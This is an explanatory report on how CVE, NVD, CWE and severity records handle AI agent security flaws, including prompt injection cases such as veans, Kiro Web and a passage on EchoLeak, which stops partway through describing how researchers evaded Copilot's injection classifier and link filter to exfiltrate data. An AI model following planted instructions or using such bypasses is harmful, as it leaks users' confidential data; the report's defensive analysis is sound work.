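# Building a Trustworthy Record of AI Agent Security Incidents

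## Vulnerability records, incident records and AI agents

A vulnerability record is a public entry for one security flaw in a software product. It gives the flaw a name that the vendor, customers and researchers can all use. The best-known collection is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation has maintained since 1999 with US government funding. An incident record describes an event, such as a break-in, a leak or a deleted database.

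Vulnerability records and incident records were designed with ordinary software in mind, before AI agents were widely used. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, data and permissions. It might read someone's email, run code on a server and send replies in that person's name. People want to know how often agents fail, who is affected and whether things are getting worse, and the answers can only be as good as these records.

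### Weakness, vulnerability, attack technique, incident

WinRAR, a Windows program for opening compressed archives, is a convenient example because its 2025 flaw appears in nearly every kind of record.

The underlying mistake was path traversal, which has occurred in many programs. A program trusts a file path that came from outside, and a file ends up in a folder where it doesn't belong. This is a weakness, which CWE (the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community catalogue of such mistakes) defines as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability.

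The vulnerability was the particular instance of a weakness in the Windows version of WinRAR. A specially made archive could run an attacker's code on the victim's computer, according to the copy of the record in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities (*CVE-2025-8088*, 2025). An attack technique is the method an attacker uses to achieve that result. Here the attackers hid their file paths in "alternate data streams", a Windows feature that lets a file carry hidden extra data. MITRE catalogues such methods separately from vulnerabilities (CVE) and weaknesses (CWE).

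An incident is a single use of the technique against a real target, such as the July 2025 attack by RomCom, a hacking group with links to Russia.

Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents don't correspond one to one. The same weakness can lie behind many vulnerabilities, and one vulnerability can figure in thousands of incidents or in none. An incident can also happen without any vulnerability, as when an employee hands over a password or an agent deletes the wrong files with no attacker involved.

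AI has its own versions of these collections. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sort them the same way: the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) for flaws, MITRE's ATLAS for attack techniques, and the AI Incident Database for events. The last of these has fields that no CVE record has, such as the organisation that deployed the system and the people it harmed or nearly harmed. (Databases disagree on whether an event without harm counts as an incident.)

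### The path of a CVE record

Researchers at the security company ESET spotted a malicious archive on 18 July 2025 and contacted WinRAR's developer on 24 July. ESET told Help Net Security that the developer had a fix in a test version the same day (*WinRAR zero-day exploited by RomCom hackers in targeted attacks*). The finished version, 7.13, came out on 30 July. The public CVE record followed on 8 August, three weeks after ESET spotted the archive, and until then the flaw behind these known attacks had no public record.

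A CVE number comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign numbers within a set scope. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports 458 CNAs in 40 countries by mid-2025. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most fitting scope, often the vendor, a right of first refusal on assigning a number.

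The next step after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public. If it is public and the CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to number it. If the flaw is secret and the vendor decides there is no vulnerability, the person who asked for a number has to open a dispute. If the vendor isn't a CNA, MITRE acts as the authority of last resort and will take a request from the discoverer when the vendor won't file one or can't be reached.

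The CNA writes the first version of the record. The record must name at least one affected product, give the flaw's type or cause, describe the flaw in prose and link to a public reference. The rules recommend but do not require a CWE label for the cause, and a severity score is optional. Records do not always follow the rules. For example, the description of the WinRAR flaw names its three finders, although the rules forbid crediting people in the description.

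The record usually appears within about an hour in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. Under the NVD's 2026 policy, only some records qualify for enrichment. According to the NVD, staff enrich a record by reading its references, searching the web for other public information, and adding a CWE label, product identifiers and, if the record lacks one, a severity score. A colleague checks the result before publication.

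The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the scorer rates eight properties, including whether the attacker needs an account and whether a victim has to do something, and a formula turns the ratings into a number from 0 to 10. The WinRAR flaw scored 8.4, according to SC Media's *WinRAR zero-day exploited by RomCom threat group*. Scores are less precise than the decimal point makes them look. Zhang and colleagues compared flaws that both a CNA and the NVD had scored, and for 194 of 266 CNAs, the typical (median) record differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight properties.

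The product identifier matters most to a company's own defences. It is a machine-readable name for a vendor, product and version, in a format called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), and NVD keeps the official dictionary. A company's scanner holds an inventory of what is on each machine and compares it with the identifiers. A laptop with WinRAR 7.12 matches "versions before 7.13" and goes on the list for patching. Matching is automatic, so nobody has to read the description, but a scanner that relies on these identifiers can miss a machine when an identifier is missing or wrong. For example, other programs include WinRAR's Windows unpacking library and need the same fix, but a search for WinRAR by name won't find them.

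CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was the last contributor to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-8088* (2025). On 12 August it added a block that marked exploitation as active and the technical impact as total, and it added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

| Part of the record | Who writes it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | The CNA | Everyone, as a shared name |
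| Description, affected products, references | The CNA | Administrators and researchers |
| Weakness label (CWE) | The CNA, the NVD or both | People who count kinds of flaw |
| Severity score (CVSS) | The CNA, or the NVD if the CNA gave none | Teams that decide what to patch first |
| Product identifier (CPE) | Usually the NVD, sometimes the CNA | Scanners |
| Exploitation status and KEV entry | CISA | Federal agencies, and companies that follow their lead |

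CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw to the KEV catalogue: it must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on decoy machines, but a researcher's demonstration does not. A KEV entry is therefore good evidence that an attacker tried to exploit the flaw, but not of how many victims there were.

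The catalogue has legal force for US federal agencies. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that bases patching deadlines on whether a flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control it gives them. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the shortest deadline is three days, and agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS score. A flaw without a CVE number can't enter the catalogue, however often attackers exploit it.

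### How prompt injection works

A language model receives a single text input and produces more text. For an agent, that input includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched along the way, such as emails, web pages, files and the output of other programs. The model receives all of this as text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by getting words into the input that the model then follows as if they were instructions.

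In the direct form, the attacker types the prompt. A November 2026 CVE record for REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, describes how a user with an ordinary account could get the product's chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The damage was modest, and the record has a medium severity score.

People who deploy agents worry mainly about the indirect form, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read later. When a user asks the agent for help with an ordinary task, the agent fetches the planted content, the model mistakes it for an instruction, and the agent acts on it with the user's permissions, so the attacker never has to log in to the user's account.

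Another November record describes the simplest form of this mechanism, in veans, a tool from the task-management project Vikunja. The tool copied project titles and task descriptions word for word into the text that a coding agent treats as authoritative. Anyone who could edit the project could put instructions in a title or description, and a colleague's agent might then follow them and change that colleague's files or run commands.

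Filtering provides limited protection against prompt injection. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (CWE-1427), the CWE catalogue's entry for prompt injection, explains that models treat all instructions as legitimate, so they often cannot tell malicious ones from the rest. For the same reason, vendors and researchers disagree over whether a successful injection is a product vulnerability or a known limit of the technology.

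### Why agents strain the records

An agent may act differently when given the same task twice. Developers usually have the model choose each next word partly at random, and small differences grow over dozens of steps. A CVE record has no natural place for this variation. It marks a version of a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and the rules don't require an attack's success rate.

Suppose a planted instruction works in 2 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent. A tester who tries it ten times has an 82 per cent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of never seeing it work. A company whose agent reads the same instruction a hundred times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. "We could not reproduce it" is therefore a much weaker reply to a report about an agent than to one about WinRAR.

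The fault can also lie in how parts combine. On 25 November 2026, Amazon published a record for Kiro Web, its hosted coding agent, under the same CWE entry. Kiro Web handled certain content unsafely, so if the agent repeated an attacker's text back to the user, the text could run commands in the user's development environment. This happened "in combination with agents running specific models", and Amazon gave five examples, from DeepSeek v3.2 to Qwen3-coder-next. The record lists only Kiro Web as affected, which is reasonable because Kiro Web is the part Amazon could repair. The NVD's format can express some combinations, such as an application that is vulnerable only on a certain operating system, but Amazon named the models only in the prose description, which scanners don't process.

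Kiro Web had a defect that someone could fix, but an agent may be open to attack even when each of its tools works exactly as its maker intended. If an agent can read incoming email, open private files and send requests to outside websites, a stranger's email could cause it to send a private file outside the company. A CVE record has to name a product, and it isn't obvious which product that would be in this case.

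Hosted products are also harder to identify by version. Anyone with a copy of WinRAR can check whether it is version 7.12. A hosted product runs on the vendor's computers, and the vendor can replace the code, the instructions or the model overnight without giving customers a new version number. Amazon instead gave a range of dates, from 18 May to 30 October 2026. A customer who wants to know whether a particular run in August was affected can only compare its date with that range. The end date is also slightly inconsistent, because the description puts the flaw "before" 30 October while the version field includes that day.

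The CVE rules do allow for hosted products, and they require the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" when every product in a record is available only as a hosted service. Amazon's record doesn't have this tag. If customers cannot run Kiro Web themselves, the
record should have it, and without it, anyone who searches for hosted flaws by tag will miss this one.

### Coverage, classification, comparability

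Three tests show how far anyone can rely on a record of agent failures. Each can fail while the other two hold.

Coverage is whether a failure is recorded at all. The CVE Program forbids CNAs to reject a flaw merely because the technology is artificial intelligence, but the incentive to record one is weaker. The rules urge a CNA to disclose a flaw and assign it a number when it could cause significant harm, or when someone other than the vendor has to act or assess the risk. The vendor of a hosted agent makes the repair itself, so the decision often depends on the vendor's own opinion of how much harm the flaw could have done. Amazon disclosed a flaw in Kiro Web even though, as it wrote, "No customer action is required". Another vendor could read the same rules and not disclose a similar flaw.

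The KEV catalogue also has a coverage problem. CISA describes exploitation as the execution of malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. An email that persuades an agent to forward a document may contain no code, so it may not fit this description. The catalogue also lists only vulnerabilities with a clear remedy for the affected organisation to apply, which makes it of little use when the vendor has already applied the remedy.

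Finding a gap in a database's coverage requires starting with an event known from another source and checking whether the database has a record of it, because the database's own entries don't show what is missing.

A vulnerability record can carry the wrong weakness label. On 3 December 2026 IBM published a record for a flaw in its IBM i operating system that let a logged-in user gain administrator powers, because the system called a program library without specifying which one. This is an old kind of flaw and doesn't involve a language model, but the record's only weakness label is CWE-1427, prompt injection. A listing in early December showed 32 records with that label, so anyone who used it to count prompt injections would have included at least one by mistake, and could have found the error only by reading the descriptions.

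The label is also less settled than its title suggests. According to the CWE entry, indirect injection, where the prompt draws on a source the product should never have trusted, might have a different weakness as its root cause. Labellers have labelled such cases differently. The veans record, a clear case of indirect injection, has only CWE-1427, while a record from the same week for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source tool, has a second label for mixing untrusted data with trusted data.

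Records are comparable if they can go into the same count. That depends on the counting unit, the rule for what one record stands for. In CVE the unit is a flaw that someone can fix independently of others, so ten products that share the same faulty code get one CVE number. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, so counting reports instead of incidents would roughly quadruple the total. AVID accepts entries that CVE would not. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce one about a model that rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. This is a defect, but it gives an attacker no access to anything.

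Even within CVE, the number of records for prompt injection depends on a technical judgement that nobody has settled. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functions, the CNA has to decide whether there is a secure way to use them. If there is, each insecure implementation gets its own CVE number; otherwise, they all share one. For agents built on the same language model, someone who believes that careful design can contain prompt injection should therefore expect a separate record for each badly designed agent, perhaps hundreds in total. Others could argue for a single record if they accept the CWE entry's description of the model as unable to tell instructions apart. In practice, CNAs have numbered the products separately, which the rules also recommend in cases of doubt. But a different judgement could change the total by a large factor without a single additional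 attack.

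## The National Vulnerability Database: missing details and wrong labels

A new CVE record often lacks a product identifier, and some also lack a weakness label or a severity score. Until 2026, NIST aimed to add these missing details to every record. On 15 April 2026, it began adding them only to records that meet certain criteria (NIST, 2026). If a record for an agent tool doesn't meet the criteria, it may have a CVE number and a description but nothing that a company's scanner can match against the company's inventory.

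The recorded details are sometimes wrong too. In the summer of 2026, one research team published a study that checked weakness labels against the code behind the flaws, and another published a comparison of the severity scores that different organisations had given to the same flaw.

### NIST's April 2026 decision

NIST's reason was the volume of submissions, which rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST's staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that dated from early 2024.

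The volume has grown further since then. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. By 18 November, the total had already passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Even if NIST's staff matched their 2025 output, they could enrich fewer than half of the 2026 records.

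Records that don't meet the criteria still appear in the NVD. Their status was at first "Not Scheduled", the name that appears in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). In the version of the announcement that NIST updated on 17 April, it is "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog out of the queue, meaning every unenriched record that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026. (No flaws from the KEV catalogue were among them, because staff had always dealt with those first.)

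Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and staff will schedule it "as resources allow". This helps a company that already knows about a flaw in its software, but not one that relies on its scanner to find out.

NIST also stopped giving routine second opinions on severity. Before April, its staff scored every record, even if the CNA had already done so. Now they generally leave the CNA's score alone, but may add their own if they notice that the CNA's conflicts with CVSS guidelines or the public evidence. The second scores duplicated effort, as NIST said, but they were also a check on vendors that score flaws in their own products. Staff also used to re-examine an enriched record whenever somebody modified it. Now they do so only if they know of a change that materially affects the details.

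### Which agent tools meet the criteria

NIST gives priority to three groups of flaws:

- flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, which staff aim to enrich within one business day of their addition
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as Executive Order 14028 defines it

Software is defined as critical if it (1) runs with elevated privileges, (2) has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, (3) controls access to data or to operational technology, such as industrial equipment, or (4) performs a function critical to trust or works outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access. Software that depends on a component with one of these attributes also counts as critical.

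None of this mentions AI or agents. A vendor may describe its agent as critical software, but NIST's staff decide whether it qualifies, and an outsider can only compare the product with the four attributes. A coding agent that runs commands on a developer's computer is likely to qualify because it has direct access to computing resources, while a chatbot that only rewrites pasted text is unlikely to.

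Many agent tools fall between the two. Amazon's Kiro Web can run commands in a user's development environment, so it probably counts as critical. The veans tool, which passes project text to a coding agent, needs few privileges of its own, and the harm comes from what the coding agent does next. Whether veans counts as critical depends on whether NIST's staff consider only the tool or also the agent it passes text to.

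Some agents may qualify because they are part of software that does. Help Net Security's list of critical categories includes web browsers, operating systems and systems that manage identities and logins, so a flaw in an agent inside a browser could qualify.

The government-use criterion could cover many more agents, but the NVD's policy doesn't list the products that government agencies use. The KEV catalogue is narrower because it includes only flaws that someone has tried to exploit. The reliable way to tell whether a particular agent record qualifies is to check its status in the NVD.

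### How often the weakness labels are wrong

Researchers have complained about NVD data for years. In *Cleaning the NVD* (2021), Anwar and colleagues studied problems with publication dates, affected products, severity scores and vulnerability types. In 2025 another team built FixV2W, which flags labels that break MITRE's rules, such as a broad category that MITRE prohibits on CVE records. Checks of this kind use only the record and the catalogue, so they can't catch a permitted label that doesn't fit the flaw. Someone has to read the code to find that mistake.

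Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, with AI models as the readers. They took 15,556 CVE records from 2017 to 2026 for open-source software with public fixes on GitHub. A fix shows which lines the developers changed, and is usually better evidence of the cause than a description of what an attacker could do.

The researchers started from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses because a classifier trained on NVD labels would have learned the mistakes they wanted to find. For each of the 842 weaknesses that MITRE allows as labels, a language model wrote a profile with eight fields, including the root cause, the conditions that trigger the flaw, the security property it breaks and the similar weaknesses that people confuse with it.

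For each CVE record, an AI agent then gathered the description, the security advisory, the fix and the relevant code, and filled in the same eight fields. A second agent compared this profile with the catalogue, narrowed the 842 weaknesses to a short list one field at a time, and scored each remaining candidate from 0 to 100. If the best candidate was too uncertain, the second agent asked the first agent to find specific evidence, such as whether a fix changed a size calculation or only a bounds check. It could do this up to three times.

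A mismatch between the predicted label and the NVD's doesn't prove that the NVD is wrong, because entries in the CWE catalogue overlap and two people can reasonably choose different ones. The researchers therefore had a separate program, the Arbitrator, judge every mismatch against the evidence. It ran on a model from a different company, which makes it less likely that both programs would make the same mistakes.

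| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The NVD label and the prediction match exactly | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The labels overlap and both are defensible | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| The NVD label is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts or doesn't support the NVD label | 564 | 3.63% |
| The prediction is wrong and the NVD label is right | 2,380 | 15.30% |

Only 3.63 per cent of records had an NVD label that the evidence didn't support, so the top row doesn't mean that half of all NVD labels are wrong. Another 31.37 per cent had a defensible alternative. For the remaining 65 per cent (the top and bottom rows together), the audit produced no better label than the NVD's, including the bottom-row records, where the classifier made the mistake.

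Some labels are defensible but unhelpful. More than 16 per cent of the records had a label that MITRE discourages or prohibits, such as "improper input validation", which could describe a large share of all software flaws. With such a label, a developer has to read the advisory or the code to find out what went wrong.

The reliability of these figures depends on the two programs. The researchers tested the classifier on 100 records, where it chose the exact label 85 per cent of the time and a defensible one 92 per cent of the time. With a single prompt, the same underlying model chose the exact label only 46 per cent of the time, so the evidence-gathering and step-by-step comparison made a large difference. However, two of the researchers selected those 100 records because the NVD's label was clearly right, and clear cases are probably easier. In the full set, the classifier was plainly wrong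 15.30 per cent of the time, about twice as often as in the test.

The Arbitrator judged 90 of its 100 test cases correctly. It missed 16 per cent of the wrong labels but rarely flagged a correct one. Wrong labels are much less common in real records, so a larger share of its flags there were false. Two researchers reviewed all 564 flagged labels by hand and confirmed that 434, or 77 per cent, were wrong. These confirmed errors make up 2.8 per cent of the corpus. The true error rate could be higher, because the Arbitrator misses some errors and did not check records where the classifier and the NVD agreed on the same wrong label.

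### A consequence labelled as a cause

CVE-2026-26014 is one of the confirmed errors. It concerns a program that uses AES-GCM, a common encryption method. AES-GCM encrypts each message using a number called a nonce, which must never be reused with the same key. The flawed program generated its nonces at random, so two messages could end up with the same one. An attacker who finds such a pair can recover the authentication key, which protects messages against tampering, and then forge messages.

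The root cause is nonce reuse, which has its own entry in the catalogue, CWE-323. The NVD record instead labels the flaw CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. A key is exposed, but only because a nonce is reused. Anyone searching the NVD by label for nonce reuse will therefore miss this flaw, and it will be included in counts of information leaks. The record's description mentions the nonce reuse, so this information was available without the code.

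Confusion of a consequence with its cause was the most common of six patterns among the 434 confirmed errors.

| Pattern | Share | What the evidence shows in one case | What the NVD label describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence instead of cause | 23.1% | Reuse of a nonce | Exposure of sensitive information |
| Wrong sub-type | 21.3% | A read past the end of a buffer in the text editor Vim | A write past the end of a buffer |
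| Wrong interpreter for injected text | 19.5% | Text from a log file runs as Python code | Injection into a database query |
| Wrong kind of access failure | 15.3% | An outside login attaches to an existing account with the same email address | Missing authentication |
| Discouraged label, wrong branch | 10.3% | A missing check on a language setting | "Business logic errors" |
| Unsupported extra label | 7.8% | Cross-site scripting | Cross-site scripting and command injection |

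A further 3.9 per cent involved files and paths and fitted none of the six. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent.)

No simple rule would correct these labels, because the 434 errors involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels. Only one pair, a buffer read mislabelled as a buffer write, came up regularly. In about 80 per cent of cases the right label belonged to a different family of weaknesses, so even a count by broad family would be wrong.

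Enrichment sometimes introduced the error. In the login case, the NVD added an unsuitable label to the suitable one the CNA had chosen. Another record, CVE-2024-42477, appeared with the right label on 12 August 2024. Three days later, NVD staff added a second label for a memory leak, which the evidence doesn't support. Less enrichment will mean more gaps but fewer errors of this kind.

Nong and colleagues suggest using the CNA's name to judge how far to trust a label, because exact matches varied more between CNAs than between years, projects or programming languages. At Wordfence, a WordPress security company, 84 per cent of labels matched exactly, compared with 39 per cent at the Linux company Red Hat. These raw rates partly reflect how hard each CNA's cases are. Wordfence deals with many cross-site scripting flaws, in which an attacker's script runs in a victim's browser, and labels for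 that weakness matched exactly 89 per cent of the time across the corpus. Labels on critical flaws were no better than labels on medium ones.

The researchers also conclude, on weak evidence, that labelling has worsened over time. The share of contradicted labels was 1 per cent in 2017 and 2.5 per cent in 2018, peaked at 6 per cent in 2019, and has stayed between 2.9 and 4.8 per cent since, with no upward trend. They also point to a fall in exact or defensible labels, from 86 per cent in 2017 to 78 per cent in 2026. Nearly three-quarters of that fall comes from the classifier's mistakes, which became more frequent on recent records and aren't evidence against the NVD.

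### Severity scores that depend on the scorer

CVSS scores leave more room for judgement than weakness labels, which can be fairly clearly right or wrong, at least when the fix is public. Zhang and colleagues examined 44,180 records that both the NVD and a CNA had scored by January 2025. For 73 per cent of CNAs, the typical record differed from the NVD's, but this figure gives small and large CNAs equal weight. Among the individual records that the researchers used for their statistical analysis, about 61 per cent had conflicting ratings.

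The size of the disagreement varied widely. At VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns CVE numbers, the typical record differed from the NVD's on three of the eight properties. Oracle agreed with the NVD most closely. Scorers disagreed especially about the impact on the victim, the privileges the attacker needs, how complex the attack is and whether the victim has to do something.

Some organisations were also inconsistent in their own ratings. Zhang and colleagues found 291 descriptions that appeared word for word on more than one Microsoft record, and for 207 of them, Microsoft's ratings differed between records. Some of these differences are reasonable, because Microsoft may use the same template for different kinds of flaw. But when the researchers grouped records with the same description, weakness label and product, Microsoft's ratings still differed within 75 of the 159 groups.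 The NVD's own ratings differed within 62.

To find out why, they showed examples to the NVD's staff, representatives of six CNAs and seven other experts, and sorted the explanations into eight causes. Two are about missing information. The description may be too thin to justify a rating, or the CNA may know things about the product that the NVD's staff can't see. Each of these two causes applied to five of the twelve cases the researchers listed. Some CNAs explain only their unusual ratings in their advisories, and some submit wrong data by mistake. Records with the same description may involve different weaknesses or products. The CVSS specification is ambiguous in places. If a flaw allows several attacks, scorers may rate different ones. Sometimes both scores are right, for example when a Linux distributor enables by default a protection that the original software leaves off.

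A 2019 flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers, shows how hard it is to agree on a rating. SUSE and Red Hat rated the attack as complex, while the NVD and Canonical did not. SUSE rated the privileges the attacker needs as low, and the other three rated them as none. The researchers then asked two analysts who had carried out the attack themselves. Unlike all four organizations, the analysts rated the privileges as high, because the attacker has to be an administrator inside the container.

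Zhang and colleagues report an improvement since 2025. The share of CNAs whose typical record differs from the NVD's fell from 48 per cent to 16 per cent, on a looser measure than the one behind the 73 per cent. The looser measure counts a record as agreement if only the CNA scored it, so the share would also fall if the NVD scored fewer records. NIST's April decision will lower the share further, even if nobody scores more carefully. Longer descriptions are better evidence of progress. Descriptions of ten words or fewer fell from more than 20 per cent of the total before 2025 to 2.4 per cent afterwards.

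These disagreements matter to anyone who builds software that relies on the scores. The researchers rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a language model that predicts CVSS ratings from descriptions, and tested it separately on each CNA's records. Its accuracy fell most, by about 40 per cent, on Wordfence's ratings of whether an attack requires the victim to do something, but it also fell sharply for several properties at VulDB. A model trained on one organisation's scores partly learns that organisation's habits. The researchers also examined 100 papers that mention CVSS, from leading security and software conferences between 2021 and 2025, and judged that the choice of source could substantially change the results of 25.

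### How AI-found bugs affect volume and quality

Some of the growth in CVE records comes from people using AI to look for flaws. The CVE Program held an online forum about this on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered (CVE Program, 2026).

In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to give flaws names, so a longer list isn't a sign of disaster. More organisations now look for flaws and report them, including ones that would once have gone unrecorded, and only a small fraction of the records call for urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published flaws has grown much faster than the number that attackers use.

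Gamblin's colleague Ben Edwards looked for the effect of AI in how many CVEs individual CNAs published. He saw signs of recent growth but warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. People still have to check a flaw that an AI tool finds, coordinate with the vendor and write it up before it becomes a CVE record. CVE counts therefore lag behind what the tools find and also depend on how many reviewers are available.

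Many of those reviewers are struggling. In a survey during the forum, some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Duplicates and false alarms were common. Several participants said that obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, but that wrong reports now often look professional and take longer to reject. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects said that automation had saved them little work. Others had better experiences and used AI to draft CVE descriptions, reproduce flaws and translate reports. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run, and most attendees handled reports, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of problem than of how common they are.

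Gamblin is right that a count of flaws is a poor measure of danger. More flaws still mean more work to keep the records accurate, because each record needs a label, a score and a list of affected products, and somebody has to check them. Daniel Larson of CISA described cases where AI tools find a flaw in an abandoned project and it isn't clear which organisation should assign the flaw a number. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to work out which downstream products a flaw affects.

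AI could also help fill in the records, but two talks at the forum suggest caution. Erick Galinkin of Nvidia said that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, particularly when someone asks a model directly for a CVSS score. Models may do better if they rate each property separately against its definition. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact CWE label. However, Okeke compared the models' answers with NVD labels and acknowledged that some of those labels may be wrong, so some of the models' apparent errors could be mistakes in the database.

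Nong and colleagues are more optimistic about their own tool. Three people with security knowledge took a median of 4.2 minutes to label a record, while the tool took about one minute. The researchers' simulation started with a backlog of about 27,000 records at the end of 2025, a figure they attribute to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). In the simulation, one copy of the tool, running 160 hours a month, cleared the labelling backlog within a few months.

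The simulation assumes 3,500 new records a month, which matches the 42,000 that NIST enriched in 2025 but is fewer than it received. By mid-September 2026, the average was closer to 7,900 a month. At that rate, one copy of the tool would need about a year and a half instead of about five months. Extra copies are cheap (the tool cost about seven cents per record), so the limit is the number of people who can review its answers. The tool also does not fill in missing product identifiers.

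NIST is considering wider changes. In August 2026 it published 30 questions about how to modernise the NVD and use more automation, with comments due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Some are about whether current vulnerability identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment shaped by AI (ANSI, 2026, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*). CISA has published its own plan for better CVE records, which covers the programme's governance, participants and data systems, and the content of records.

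### Which faults should carry over to agent records

NIST has no separate policy for AI, so agent records have the same gaps in enrichment as any others. A company needs a product identifier to find out which of its developers have installed a vulnerable open-source agent. A missing identifier does less harm for a hosted agent, because there is usually no installed copy for the company's scanner to find.

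Labellers will probably confuse cause and consequence in agent flaws too. Suppose an agent follows instructions in an email and sends a private file to a stranger. The obvious result is a leak of information, so a labeller could easily choose CWE-200, as in the nonce case, even though the cause is how the agent treats text from outside. The NVD's staff also use only a subset of the CWE catalogue. If a weakness specific to language models isn't in that subset, they have to choose a more general one.

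One of the audit's confirmed errors involves prompt injection. CVE-2024-25639 concerns an AI application that displayed a model's answers without cleaning them first. If the application read a web document containing an attacker's instructions, the model's answer could run a script in the user's browser. The CNA correctly labelled this as cross-site scripting. During enrichment, the NVD added command injection, which means running commands on the computer's operating system, but nothing in the evidence supports that label. Such errors therefore do happen with AI products, though we can't estimate how often from one case.

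The best figures for a single agent come from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act on a user's computer. Of its 102 CVE records in the corpus, 44 per cent had labels that matched exactly, slightly below the average. The evidence contradicted only one label, compared with about four expected at the average rate. Chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that OpenClaw's labels are better than most.

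Even those 102 records may be of little use for studying failures peculiar to agents. Agents can also have ordinary software flaws, such as a missing password check, and the published figures don't separate these from cases where the model followed an attacker's instructions. Authorization errors, which are mistakes about who may do what, are also likely to be common in agents, and the audit is least reliable on these. The classifier was wrong 51 per cent of the time for labels in the catalogue's group of authorization errors.

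Disagreement over severity is likely to be at least as bad for agents, although nobody has measured it, and Zhang and colleagues give no separate results for AI products. Scorers already disagreed about attack complexity and user interaction, and prompt injection makes both harder to rate. If a planted instruction works in 2 per cent of runs, one scorer may call the attack complex, and another may call it simple because the attacker only has to send more emails. If a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's messages and one of them contains the attack, scorers have to decide whether that request counts as user interaction.

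Error rates for hosted agents are the least certain. Nong and colleagues could check a label because the fix was public, and they warn that their rates may not apply to closed software. Vendors of hosted agents rarely publish a fix, and for some flaws they don't publish a CVE record either. When Amazon repaired Kiro Web, customers got a description and a range of dates. An auditor with only the vendor's description has the same text as the person who chose the label, and can't tell whether it leaves out the real cause.

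Agreement between scorers is no substitute for that evidence. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, CNAs for hosted services disagreed with the NVD much less often than other CNAs did. When the NVD had scored first, their odds of disagreeing were roughly a fifth as high. These CNAs may score carefully, or the NVD's staff may have had little information beyond what the vendor told them.

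## EchoLeak: a prompt injection that received a CVE number

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Until Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, an outsider could send a Copilot user an email that caused Copilot to leak confidential data, without the user clicking on anything. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found the flaw. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

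Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2025-32711, even though customers had nothing to install. The CVE record is accurate in most respects, but it doesn't contain the words "prompt injection" or the CWE label for prompt injection. Anyone who counts prompt injections by searching for either will miss one of the best-known cases.

### How the attack worked

When a user asks Copilot a question, it searches the user's emails and files for relevant material and adds this to the model's input. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same input as a confidential report. Microsoft had foreseen the danger and built several barriers. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how Aim's researchers got past four of them:

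1. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections. The researchers worded their instructions as an ordinary request to the person receiving the email, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. However, it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The researchers had Copilot use another way, which puts the web address on a separate line. The address contained the stolen data, so the attacker would receive the data if the user clicked on the link.
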